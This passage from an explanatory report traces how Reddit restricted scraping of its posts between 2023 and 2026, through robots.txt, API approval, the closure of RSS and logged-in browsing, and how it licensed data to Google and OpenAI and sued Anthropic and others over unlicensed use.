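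All these conditions apply to Reddit's partners, not to scrapers. A company that claimed the 2023 terms did not bind it could say the same about the new policy, which also described most of Reddit as "accessible to everyone, even without an account". The policy was more useful as a notice, because after May 2024 a scraper could hardly claim not to know that Reddit let people read its posts but objected to companies copying them in bulk.

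### The robots.txt change

In late June 2024, Reddit gave crawlers the same notice through its robots.txt file, where a website states which crawlers may visit which pages. The new version, reproduced by Circuit Bulletin, links to the Public Content Policy and contains one rule. Its first line, `User-agent: *`, applies the rule to every crawler, and its second, `Disallow: /`, bars them from every page. Reports of when it took effect range from 24 June to 1 July.

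Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, told The Verge that Reddit's new robots.txt file was "a signal to those who don't have an agreement with us". He added that allowing a crawler in robots.txt has never meant that its owner may use the data however it likes. On Lee's view, the owners of the many crawlers allowed by Reddit's previous file had permission only to visit the pages, which matters for the copies they made then.

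The robots.txt file works only on crawlers whose operators respect it. Google says of such instructions that "it's up to the crawler to obey them", in guidance quoted by APH Networks' *Reddit Tries to Block Bots, Web Crawlers*. A week before Reddit's announcement, the licensing start-up TollBit warned publishers that several AI firms were getting around robots.txt, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). *Wired* had already found that Perplexity, an AI search company, was probably doing so.

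Reddit also continued to slow down or block unfamiliar crawlers at its servers. This can stop a company that ignores robots.txt if Reddit can tell the company's crawler from an ordinary visitor's browser.

The change probably hurt open corpora more than the companies Reddit was complaining about. Most open corpora depend on Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt. Commercial developers willing to disguise their own crawlers lost much less.

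### Search engines

The new rule did not distinguish between crawlers that index pages for search engines and crawlers that gather training data. On 24 July 2024, 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek, a small independent search engine, no longer returned full results from Reddit. Searches for Reddit pages from the past week returned nothing on Bing and seven links, all without descriptions, on DuckDuckGo.

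Engadget's *AI search engines that don’t pay up can’t index Reddit content* confirmed the Bing result but found that Brave still worked, although Laptop Mag listed Brave among those affected. Search engines that draw on Google's index also kept their Reddit results. The others could still show old threads, as Tom's Guide's *Reddit is now blocking Bing search* noted, but not new ones.

Google had signed a licence with Reddit earlier that year, in a deal reportedly worth $60 million annually. Reddit said the block was "not at all related to our recent partnership with Google", according to Search Engine Roundtable. It told Engadget that Google's rivals had not agreed to its requirements on AI training, and that it was in talks with several of them.

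Both statements may be true, but only if the first is read narrowly. Google may not have asked Reddit to shut out rival search engines, but Reddit now required an agreement before admitting a search engine, and Google already had one. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed to a sign that Reddit treated Google differently. Reddit appeared to return a different robots.txt file when someone requested it through one of Google's testing tools, which sent the request from Google's own network.

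Reddit had a reason to involve search engines. Google and Microsoft both run search engines and build AI products, and a website can't see what a company does with a page after its crawler has saved it, so a promise not to train on the posts is about the only protection available. But the rule put the same burden on search companies that didn't want to train a model, and critics complained that it strengthened Google's hold on search. The arrangement has since prompted antitrust counterclaims against Reddit.

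### The Internet Archive

When Reddit changed its robots.txt file, it promised that researchers and "good faith actors" such as the Internet Archive would keep their access. About a year later, in August 2025, Reddit said it would restrict the Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves dated copies of web pages, to the Reddit homepage. 9to5Mac reported that the Wayback Machine could no longer save subreddits, posts, comments or user profiles.

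Reddit spokesman Tim Rathschmidt said that AI companies had been scraping Reddit posts from the Wayback Machine, according to MediaPost's *Reddit To Block Wayback Machine In Effort To Prevent Content Scraping*. Reddit did not accuse the Archive itself of training AI. The limits would stay until the Archive could defend its site and comply with the policies of the platforms it copied.

As with Pushshift, Reddit cut off the supply of new copies but left the old ones in place.

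Reddit's block on the Internet Archive most hurts people who need proof of what a thread said on a particular day. Journalists and historians use the Wayback Machine for this because users can edit or delete their posts at any time. Archived copies of the homepage are a poor substitute. Willison, citing The Verge in *Reddit will block the Internet Archive*, noted that they mainly record which posts and headlines were popular that day.

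By April 2026, 241 websites were also blocking the Archive's crawler, including those of 23 news organizations, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, replied that it has controls to prevent large-scale extraction. If those controls work well, the blocks keep pages out of a public record and add little protection. But Reddit's account suggests that at least some AI companies had gotten past the controls.

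### Approval for API access

Until early November 2025, a developer could register a program and create an API key, the code that identifies the program to Reddit, without the company's review. Reddit ended this with its Responsible Builder Policy. Since then, it has had to approve each new application, according to Molehill, a blog about automation.

Approval gave Reddit a way to enforce its 2023 distinction between commercial and non-commercial use. Previously, a company could describe itself as a hobbyist and collect data until Reddit noticed. Reddit could now ask what a program was for before the program made its first request. Approval still did not stop scrapers that never applied for a key.

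The policy also affected developers who mainly wanted to publish posts. Postpone, a social media scheduling service, stopped publishing to Reddit automatically on 1 December 2025. It now sends users a phone notification when a post is due, and they publish it themselves in Reddit's app. Postpone told customers that Reddit had been flagging more and more posts made through the API over the previous 18 months. Reddit evidently wanted to limit automated posting as well as the copying of data.

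### RSS and Old Reddit

In 2026, Reddit turned its attention to two older ways of reading the site that scrapers could also use. One was RSS, a standard format for listing a website's newest items so that other programs can check for them. With a feed reader, someone can see new posts from 20 subreddits in one place without visiting Reddit or logging in. The other was Old Reddit, the site's earlier, text-heavy design, which many long-standing users prefer.

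*Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) collects developers' accounts of how Reddit tightened its restrictions. Around the end of May, Reddit hinted to moderators that it might remove RSS, and by June it was limiting how often programs could fetch the feeds. By early July, it required a login for Old Reddit.

On 5 August, Reddit also set out its plans for the API. Bell (2026) reported in *Old Reddit could be the next casualty* that the company intended to retire public access. A Reddit administrator, however, told developers that the company would "continue to support limited public API access" while it moved outside apps onto its own platform. "It honestly won't happen this year," the administrator added in a post quoted by Rijo.

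Eight weeks later, on 30 September, Reddit replaced that assurance with a timetable.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds close |
| 30 November 2026 | Last day for developers to register for migration payments |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps and users that have not registered or responded to it |
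| March 2027 | Public API access ends for all remaining apps and users |

Reddit has not given an exact day in March. Wikipedia has dated the end of the API to November 2026, but the deadline that month was for the feeds.

Reddit appears to have closed its RSS feeds on schedule. In *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS*, Downes (2026) wrote on 13 November that Reddit was shutting them down that day. No outside report appears to confirm that Reddit stopped accepting API requests on 31 October, though nothing suggests that it postponed the change.

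Reports differ on how strict the January deadline is. TechCrunch wrote that Reddit would remove access for any developer who had not registered. Reddit's post says only that access "starts to close" for those who have neither registered nor replied to its messages. Rijo points out that the difference matters to developers still negotiating with Reddit.

### What happens to apps and feed readers

Partners with written agreements are exempt from the March closure. Other developers have to rebuild their programs on Devvit, Reddit's platform for apps that run within the site, or negotiate their own agreement. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the end of September, according to *Reddit is killing RSS feeds on 13 November, blaming AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026). Reddit is offering $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move. Its $1 million fund is enough for 1,000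 apps, or about 7% of those registered.

This is a large change for moderators, who have spent years building bots that run on their own computers and connect to Reddit through the API. A Devvit bot runs on a platform Reddit controls, under Reddit's terms and with only the functions Reddit provides. That control also makes bulk copying much easier to prevent.

Readers who used RSS have fewer options. Reddit recommends that moderators use an app that sends alerts to the chat services Discord or Slack. For everyone else, "there is no replacement", according to the copy of Reddit's announcement in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*. The Iconfactory (2026), which makes the feed app Tapestry, advised its users in October to delete their Reddit feeds or stop refreshing them. The feed reader Feedly expected its Reddit feature to survive the November closure because the feature uses the API. Unless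 Feedly has a written agreement, the March deadline will affect it too.

Reddit justified the November closure by calling RSS "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse". This is plausible, at least for new posts. A program that checks thousands of feeds every few minutes can record posts soon after they appear, which a company needs to do to answer questions about current events. A feed lists only recent items, so it can't be used to copy everything from 2015.

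Jeff Johnson, a software developer who follows Reddit by RSS, doubted the explanation. In comments that Tsai reproduced, Johnson asked why Reddit did not simply tighten the limits it had introduced in June. Reddit might reply that rate limits do little to stop a scraper that spreads its requests over many internet addresses, and that stricter limits would soon make the feeds useless for ordinary readers. Reddit has not published figures on how much scraping took place through RSS, so outsiders can't judge whether closing the feeds was necessary.

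Johnson also had to close a subreddit where customers got help with one of his products, because he had followed it by RSS and planned to leave Reddit. Moderators made similar complaints. One wrote that RSS was "the only way I find out about posts in subs like this one". The announcement to moderators drew 751 comments in four days.

The restrictions on Old Reddit are milder for now. Over the next few months, Reddit plans to limit it to moderators and people who have used it in the past six months. Reddit says they make up the vast majority of Old Reddit's users. New users will not have access, so the audience should shrink over time.

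### The move to logged-in browsing

With the feeds and the public API closing, the main way to copy Reddit posts without an agreement is still to crawl pages that open without an account. On 29 October 2026, Huffman announced that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". In July, according to ConductAtlas, Reddit was still telling users in its privacy policy that much of the information on its services was open to everyone, even people without an account.

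Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, reported that Reddit would start testing the change outside the US before the end of the year and extend it gradually. It did not say in which countries. The homepage will stay open, and people who follow a link from a search engine or a friend will still see the linked content. Reddit is still deciding what else they will see. Users won't have to give their real names, and a relaunched incognito mode in the app will let them read without affecting their accounts.

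Reddit's login plan would affect most of its visitors. *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 77.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily visitors, about 60%, were logged out in the second quarter of 2026. *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) puts the share at nearly 59% for the third quarter and describes users as very unhappy with the plan.

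Huffman said that logins would improve the experience of using Reddit, help its advertising business, fit better with safety regulations and protect its data. On data protection, he wrote that "the vast majority of unauthorized access" to Reddit happens through pages that people can open without logging in.

This is probably true, but scrapers have had little reason to log in while nearly everything was visible without an account. The figure, if Reddit published one, would therefore not show how many would give up once logging in was required. Some would open accounts instead, and Reddit's promise not to ask for real names will make that easier.

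Requiring logins would still let Reddit trace a large number of requests to an account and suspend it. Because people accept the User Agreement when they open an account, a company that scraped Reddit while logged in could also no longer say it had never agreed to Reddit's terms. This would close much of the gap that the 2023 terms left, at least for new posts.

### Scraping or advertising?

Several critics think the real motive is money. Downes, who writes about online learning, argued that scraping was "almost certainly not the real reason" for ending RSS. In support, Downes quoted an article about Huffman's earnings-call comments on the move to logins. According to the article, Huffman said logged-in users are easier to target with advertisements, harder to scrape and responsible for over 80% of revenue. These comments are good evidence that Reddit cares about advertising, but they also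 include scraping as a reason.

The 80% figure also needs a correction. Fischer quotes Huffman as saying that over 80% of revenue comes from "our app and logged-in users", which includes people who use the app without logging in. Visitors who use neither the app nor an account still bring in less than a fifth of Reddit's revenue, though logged-out visitors of all kinds make up well over half its audience. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, said logged-in users are about five times as engaged and see more advertisements.

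In *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, Heer (2026) considers three of Huffman's reasons and finds only two believable, but doesn't say which. He then accuses AI companies of scraping everything they could reach and Reddit of putting its shareholders first, so the reason he rejects is probably that logins will make Reddit better to use.

Scraping and advertising are also harder to separate than this argument implies. Marketplace's *Reddit pivots to a login-only experience* (2026) attributes the login requirement to the traffic, and therefore advertising, that Reddit has lost since AI products began summarizing its posts. If a chatbot or search engine answers a question from a Reddit thread, fewer people open the thread. On this account, Reddit objects to scraping partly because it reduces the number of visitors to the site.

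Reddit told shareholders that referrals from search engines were "down meaningfully" in the third quarter and that its daily users could fall by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth if this continued. Fischer reports that total advertising revenue still grew by 54% in a year, to $847 million for the quarter.

The fall in search traffic may explain the timing better than any increase in scraping. Reddit had tolerated scraping of its open pages for years because those pages also brought in readers from Google. As fewer readers came from Google, Reddit gained less from keeping the pages open, while its posts were becoming more valuable to AI developers. Huffman said he had resisted the change because he believes in an open internet, but that scraping and the need for personalization had changed his mind.

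Sarah Gilbert of Cornell, who had earlier campaigned for researchers' access to Reddit, told Marketplace that the login requirement would put up a wall between people and probably discourage future contributions. Gilbert takes part in r/AskHistorians, where volunteers write long answers that anyone can read. If fewer people see those answers, the volunteers have less reason to write them, and the login requirement would help reduce the supply of posts that Reddit is protecting.

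How well the new login protects those posts depends on the exception for links. If a thread still opens for anyone who arrives from a search engine, a scraper can find its address there and imitate a reader who clicked the result. Reddit can prevent this by requiring a login for linked threads too, but it would then lose much of its remaining search traffic.

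## Paid licences for Reddit data

Reddit will honour its existing data agreements after it closes the feeds and the public API, as MediaPost reported in *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Its two best-known licensees, Google and OpenAI, signed in 2024. Both had already trained models on Reddit data, so they were paying for more than old posts.

### What a licence buys

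They bought new posts, among other things. In a draft prospectus for its public share offering, submitted confidentially in February 2024, Reddit counted more than one billion submissions and 16 billion comments up to the end of 2023. Fischer reports that the total had passed 27 billion by the third quarter of 2026. Reddit users therefore wrote about 10 billion posts, more than a third of the total, after 2023. None of these are in Pushshift's public dumps, which end in March 2023.

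Scrapers can collect some of the new posts, but only as web pages, while licensees receive them through the API as structured records. In its draft prospectus, Reddit describes a paid service that delivers public discussion in real time, for uses that include behavioural analysis and algorithmic trading. It lists model training separately and predicts that developers will keep updating their models as Reddit grows. Reddit had an interest in telling investors this, but the prediction explains why it sells access by the year instead of selling the archive once.

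Reddit also says it notifies licensees when users delete posts, so that licensees can delete their copies. People who use an old dump of Reddit data get no such notice. Once a copy is deleted, a chatbot that searches posts to answer questions can no longer find it, but models already trained on the post are unchanged.

Training and display also raise different legal questions. A developer can train a model without showing anyone a Reddit post, but a chatbot that quotes a user's advice publishes that user's words. A licence can permit both and set conditions for display, such as a link to the thread.

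A licence protects its buyer from a contract claim by Reddit, which has sued several companies that use its data without one. It should also protect the buyer from most copyright claims by users, because they allow Reddit to pass on its rights in their posts. It can't cover a newspaper article that someone pasted into a comment, because that user had no rights in the article to give. European licensees still need a lawful basis for handling personal data.

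### The contracts in the prospectus

According to 404 Media, Reddit disclosed in its February 2024 prospectus that it had data licensing contracts worth at least $203 million over the next two to three years, or between $68 million and $101 million a year. That annual amount was about a tenth of Reddit's 2023 revenue of $804 million and close to its loss that year of $90.8 million.

Google's reported fee of $60 million a year would come to at most $180 million over three years. If the reported fee is right, other customers accounted for at least $23 million of the total. They did not include OpenAI, which signed its agreement three months later.

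Reddit warned in the draft that its licensing business was in its early stages and that the market was "new and evolving rapidly". Two other risks it listed also affect licensing. Users might stop contributing, which would leave less content to license, and changes to search engines might reduce traffic to the site.

The draft's section on the licensing market cites a forecast that the whole AI market outside China and Russia will reach $1 trillion in 2027. Only a tiny part of that money could go to websites that license their text, and the draft does not estimate how much companies might spend on training data.

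### The Google agreement

Google and Reddit signed their agreement in January 2024, according to The Decoder's *Reddit's data licensing practices for AI models draw FTC scrutiny*, and announced it in February. Google said it would gain access to the Data API, which would help it understand Reddit posts and display them in its products. Reddit gained access to Google's AI services and planned to use them to improve its search. Google also said the agreement did not change how it used pages its crawler could already reach.

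The announcement gave no price. The figure of $60 million a year comes from Reuters, which reported that the money was for training Google's models. The Decoder says Reddit itself expected a similar figure for 2024, but the Italian technology site Punto Informatico wrote in July 2026, in *Ricerca AI*, that there had been no official confirmation.

Reddit users have written about 3.6 billion posts a year since the end of 2023. At Reddit's list price for API calls, fetching a year's worth would cost less than $9,000. If the figure for Google's fee is right, it works out at a little under two cents per new post. Almost all of that must be for permission to use the posts, access to older ones and the quality of the service.

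### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI and Reddit announced their agreement in May 2024. OpenAI would use the Data API to bring Reddit posts into ChatGPT, especially on recent topics. Reddit would build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would become a Reddit advertising partner.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, already owned 8.7% of Reddit, a stake that Robison (2024) valued at up to about $435 million. Three months before the announcement, Robison wondered whether OpenAI could use this connection to get a deal for the API. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal.

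Neither Reddit nor OpenAI gave a price for their licensing deal. Reddit's quarterly revenue from sources other than advertising rose by about $13 million between the first and third quarters of 2024. Payments of roughly $50 million a year from OpenAI would explain the rise, but Reddit may have gained or lost other customers in the same months.

Reports on Google's agreement with Reddit focus on training, and Punto Informatico says that Google trains its Gemini models on data from Reddit's API. OpenAI's announcement of its own agreement was mostly about what ChatGPT would show its users, though the press generally reported that the agreement also covered training.

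The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much Reddit text either company uses for training or what happens when a contract ends. Reddit could stop sending new posts immediately, and it might require a former licensee to delete its stored copies. Making the licensee withdraw every model it had already trained on those posts would be much harder.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

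The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, told Reddit in a letter on 14 March 2024 that FTC staff were conducting a non-public inquiry into how the company sold, licensed or shared users' posts for AI training. The staff wanted to meet Reddit and intended to ask for documents. The letter came shortly before Reddit's shares began trading, and the company disclosed it the next day in an investor update, the *Issuer Free Writing Prospectus* (2024).

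Reddit replied that it was "not surprised" by the interest, given how new such arrangements were. It said it did not believe it had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, but warned investors that such an inquiry could lead to fines or force it to change or withdraw products.

The User Agreement helps Reddit's case, but what people were led to expect also matters under consumer protection law. Someone who wrote about an illness in 2012 could hardly have foreseen that Reddit would license the post to train a chatbot, even if the agreement allowed it.

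The FTC does not appear to have announced a finding, a settlement or the end of the inquiry. More than two years after the letter, Punto Informatico still said a full investigation might follow. The FTC can drop a non-public inquiry without announcing it, so its silence doesn't mean that it cleared Reddit. Reddit has continued to sell licences.

### What licensing earns

Reddit doesn't publish its licensing revenue separately. It is part of "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising, including Reddit's cut from sales of collectible avatars. Total other revenue is therefore the most that licensing could have earned.

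In 2023, substantially all of Reddit's revenue came from advertising. Licensing revenue began to appear in its results in the first quarter of 2024, when Reddit (2024) reported total revenue of $243.0 million, about $20 million of it from sources other than advertising. Reddit (2025) reports $36 million from these other sources for the third quarter of 2025. The 2026 figures come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). The table covers selected quarters, and amounts marked "about" are estimates calculated from reported totals and growth rates.

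| Quarter | Other revenue | Advertising revenue | Other revenue as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | $20 million | $223 million | 8.4% |
| Q3 2024 | about $34 million | about $315 million | about 10% |
| Q2 2025 | about $35 million | about $465 million | about 7% |
| Q3 2025 | $36 million | $549 million | 6.2% |
| Q4 2025 | $36 million | $690 million | 5.0% |
| Q1 2026 | about $40 million | $625 million | about 6% |
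| Q2 2026 | $43 million | $762 million | 5.3% |
| Q3 2026 | $48 million | $847 million | 5.4% |

Other revenue rose quickly as the first contracts began, then barely changed from late 2024 to the end of 2025, as one would expect if most of it came from fixed annual fees. Other revenue then grew by a third in three quarters, although Reddit had announced no new agreement with a large AI company. The growth could have come from smaller customers, fee increases written into the old contracts, or products unrelated to data.

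Advertising grew much faster, almost quadrupling between the first quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Reddit's total revenue grew to $1.3 billion in 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025, according to company filings compiled by edgar.tools. Licensing has therefore become a smaller part of the business, although it brings in more money than before. Huffman's 2024 prediction that licensing would not become Reddit's largest business seems likely to hold.

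Licensing makes up a larger share of Reddit's profit than of its sales. Reddit already runs the API and pays users nothing for their posts, so most of each fee should be profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit's adjusted earnings, which exclude tax, interest, depreciation and share-based pay, were $402 million. Reddit's "other revenue" category, which includes licensing, would have supplied 12% of that if it had cost nothing to earn.

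Licensing income mattered more when Reddit first sold shares. In the first quarter of 2024, the company had free cash flow of $29.2 million and other revenue of about two thirds that amount. Revenue isn't always received as cash in the same quarter, but the licences clearly helped a company that had been losing money look close to profitable.

### Charging for use

Under a fixed annual fee, Reddit earns no more if an AI product starts using its posts to answer ten times as many questions, and it may lose visitors. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Reddit wanted its next agreements to include "dynamic pricing", under which it would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers.

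The same month, Reddit backed Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets websites publish licence terms in a form crawlers can read. A website adds the terms to its robots.txt file. It can offer its pages free, ask for attribution, or charge a subscription. It can also set a price for each crawl or for each time an AI model uses a page to produce an answer. Other early supporters included Yahoo, Medium and Quora.

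RSL is named after RSS, the feed format that Reddit dropped 14 months later, and one of RSS's creators helped to found RSL. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, can also negotiate for many websites at once, as music rights societies do for songwriters. This would mainly help small publishers, because Google is unlikely to negotiate with each one separately. Reddit is large enough to get its own contracts, and Huffman has said he prefers individually negotiated terms.

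The standard has the same weakness as robots.txt, since a company that ignores a request not to crawl can also ignore a price. When the standard launched, no major AI company had committed to paying under it. Charging per answer is even harder to enforce, because only the AI company knows how often its model used a page. Reddit would have to rely on the company's records. It could demand the right to audit them in a negotiated contract, but not in a robots.txt file.

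### The renewal talks

Google's agreement was close to expiring by July 2026, according to Punto Informatico. This fits a three-year contract signed in January 2024. Earlier that year, Huffman said in an interview at Fast Company's conference that both sides had learned how valuable the data was since "the original two deals", and that Reddit was being "very deliberate and selective" about new ones.

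On 22 July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit was reconsidering its agreement with Google. Reddit had not decided to let the agreement lapse, so the headline of International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) was an overstatement. A spokesperson said the company was negotiating and wanted every partnership to help its business and reflect the value of its data. Reddit's shares fell by as much as 9% that day.

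Reddit's shares fell another 21% on 31 July, their worst day since the company went public, after it reported quarterly results without announcing a new licensing agreement. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to the lack of a new agreement. The reaction seems extreme when licences bring in only about 5% of revenue, especially as total sales had grown by 61%. But analysts were also worried about US user growth and visitors from Google, so the share price is a poor guide to what investors thought the licences were worth.

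Reddit's main complaint about Google is that it loses visitors to AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Huffman told investors that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit" (Bell, 2026, *Reddit's CEO Sure Seems Frustrated With Google's AI Overviews*). In *'AI Overviews Hurting The Web Ecosystem'*, Kanchwala reports Huffman's argument that the summaries give publishers little in return, and cites a Pew study which found that such summaries cut traffic to websites nearly in half. Google disputes this and says its AI features send people to a wider range of sites.

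Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, said the landscape had "changed so much" since the first agreements. According to The Straits Times, Reddit's executives now want AI products to show when an answer comes from Reddit and to direct people to the site, in addition to a fee.

By a rough calculation, those terms could be worth more than the fee. Visitors who use neither the app nor an account, many of whom come from search engines, bring in less than a fifth of Reddit's revenue. If the same share holds for advertising, they brought in at most about $170 million in the third quarter of 2026. If the true figure is close to that maximum, losing a tenth of it would cost Reddit $17 million a quarter, compared with Google's reported fee of $15 million. The calculation leaves out people who first find Reddit through Google and later open an account.

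Reddit's advertising business has so far kept growing despite the loss of search traffic. Growth slowed from 74% in the first quarter of 2026 to 54% in the third, but the earlier rate would have been hard to sustain as the business got bigger, even with steady search traffic.

Google also has considerable bargaining power. It uses the same crawler for ordinary search and AI Overviews, so a website that blocks the crawler disappears from both. According to Punto Informatico, only websites in the UK could opt out of AI Overviews and remain in ordinary search results. If the agreement lapsed, Google would lose access to the API but could still crawl Reddit's open pages, unless Reddit blocked the crawler and gave up its place in Google's search results.

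Google also has a reason to renew, because the API supplies new posts quickly and in full, which will matter more once most of Reddit requires a login. StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) suggests another reason, that a deal would keep Reddit's data away from Google's competitors. This is doubtful, since OpenAI, one of the main ones, already has a licence.

Fischer's report on the October results still lists only the two 2024 agreements and says that Reddit intends to keep licensing its data. The planned login requirement could strengthen Reddit's position in the talks, because Google's crawler can copy only the pages that Reddit lets it open. But if Reddit blocked the crawler, it would lose many of the search visitors it wants a new agreement to bring.

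## The lawsuits over unlicensed use

Because users own their posts, Reddit usually can't sue scrapers for copyright infringement, so it has relied on other legal grounds. In June 2025, it sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, mainly for breaking its User Agreement. In October 2025, it sued Perplexity and three data-scraping companies under a federal rule against bypassing technical barriers.

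As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of these companies broke the law. The judges have decided only which of Reddit's claims can go ahead, and in which court.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act stops US states from running rival copyright systems. It overrides, or "preempts", a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right the plaintiff asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work.

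Plaintiffs mostly contest the second condition. They try to show that their claim depends on an "extra element" besides copying that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. A website will probably lose if it sues someone merely for copying a page, but it has a better chance if the copying crashed its server.

Courts can also refuse to enforce state law that obstructs the purposes of the Copyright Act, even where the rights are not equivalent. This doctrine, called conflict preemption, led to the best-known defeat of a platform in a scraping case, *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd.* X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, had sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint on 9 May 2024.

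X complained that Bright Data had used X's computers without permission and had copied and sold posts. Alsup treated these as separate complaints and rejected the first because X had not shown any harm. In California, the owner of a server can sue over unwanted requests only if they impair the server or deprive the owner of its use for a substantial time. X had said only in general terms that scraping used up capacity. Alsup noted that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser does, since it can fetch one file where a browser needs dozens. He also did not count the money X had spent on keeping scrapers out as harm.

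The complaint about copying failed because of conflict preemption. X's users, like Reddit's, own their posts and give the platform a non-exclusive licence. That licence lets X use the posts but gives it no right to stop others from using them, and Alsup held that X was trying to acquire such a right through its terms of service. If he had enforced those terms, people would have needed X's permission even for copying that counts as fair use. X would also have gained control over things that nobody can copyright, such as likes, user names and short comments.

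X could ask its users for ownership of their posts, but Alsup noted that this would jeopardize X's legal protection from liability for what users publish. He wrote that X "wants it both ways". Reddit faces the same choice between seeking ownership of its users' posts and preserving that protection.

Other parts of Alsup's order help Reddit. He held that X's terms still bound Bright Data even if it had closed its account, because the company knew the terms and kept scraping. A company that has read a website's terms is therefore in a weaker position than an ordinary visitor. Reddit says it has sent cease-and-desist letters to companies that tried to get past its barriers, and those letters would help prove that the companies knew Reddit's terms.

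Alsup also wrote that copyright law should not override claims a platform brings to protect its users' privacy. X could not use this exception because it was willing to let anyone copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

In November 2024, Alsup ruled on X's revised complaint. He let X proceed with its claims about access to its systems but again rejected its scraping claims, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024). His rulings do not bind other judges, and in May he had noted that the appeals court above him had not yet decided the question.

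### Reddit's claims against Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on 4 June 2025. It accused the company of using bots to scrape posts and training Claude on them. All five of its claims rest on California law:

- breach of contract, because the User Agreement restricts scraping for commercial use;
- unjust enrichment, because Anthropic allegedly profited from Reddit's platform without authorization;
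- trespass to chattels, the same claim about interference with servers that X had made;
- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users, which include promises about their privacy;
- unfair competition.

Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site about 100,000 times. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the federal judge later cited this figure. This is not many visits for a site of Reddit's size. A single program using Reddit's free API could make that many requests in under 17 hours. If the true total is close to 100,000, Reddit will struggle to show that the bots impaired its servers, as the test Alsup applied would require. The number matters less for the contract claim, since even a few visits could break the agreement.

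On 3 July 2025, Anthropic moved the case to federal court, a step known as removal. It argued that Reddit was essentially complaining about unauthorized use of its content, which made this a copyright case. According to Rijo, Anthropic stood to gain a fair use defence, which has helped AI companies against authors whose books they used for training but doesn't apply to breach of contract.

Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back to state court. Anthropic replied that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*. A Reddit spokesperson said the case "isn't about copyright at all".

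Judge Trina Thompson sided with Reddit. She issued a tentative ruling on 20 March 2026, heard arguments on 24 March and signed the final order on 28 March. The court entered it on 30 March.

### What Judge Thompson decided

Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind that copyright covers, but she found an extra element in each of the five claims.

Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) sets out Thompson's reasoning. The User Agreement imposes duties that copyright law does not, including limits on commercial scraping. The unjust enrichment claim involved more than copying because Reddit accused Anthropic of bypassing technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance. Thompson treated the trespass and unfair competition claims much the same way. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026)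 notes that the extra element in the contract interference claim was Reddit's contractual duty to protect its users' privacy.

Her ruling decided only which court should hear the case. A defendant can't normally move a case to federal court just because it has a defence based on federal law. Anthropic needed to show "complete" preemption, in which federal law displaces the state claim so thoroughly that the claim counts as federal from the start. Reddit stressed this distinction in its motion, describing ordinary preemption as a defence for the defendant to raise on the merits. Anthropic can therefore still argue in state court that copyright law overrides Reddit's claims.

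Thompson's order is less decisive than some of its wording suggests. She wrote that "the Court finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound" by the User Agreement, but she was working from Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the contract "an allegation of a bargain". The lawyer agreed with Thompson that the User Agreement allows bots on the site but prohibits scraping, but this was not a concession that Anthropic had accepted the agreement.

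The state court still has to decide whether Anthropic accepted the agreement, what its bots collected and what harm this caused. The court also now oversees discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence to the other. Discovery could reveal how much Reddit text Anthropic collected and how it used the text, which outsiders rarely learn about a commercial model. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling on the merits since the case returned to state court.

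Conflict preemption looks like Anthropic's best argument. Thompson asked whether Reddit's rights were equivalent to copyright, but Alsup thought a platform's terms could undermine copyright law even without that equivalence. A state judge could therefore agree with Thompson about extra elements and still rule for Anthropic on Alsup's reasoning. Reddit's main loss also resembles X's, since both companies sell the access that the scrapers took without paying.

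Reddit's best reply is probably that licensing protects users' privacy better than scraping does, since licensees learn when users delete posts and scrapers don't. This argument is weaker for posts that nobody has deleted, which Reddit is willing to sell for AI training.

### Taking Reddit posts from Google

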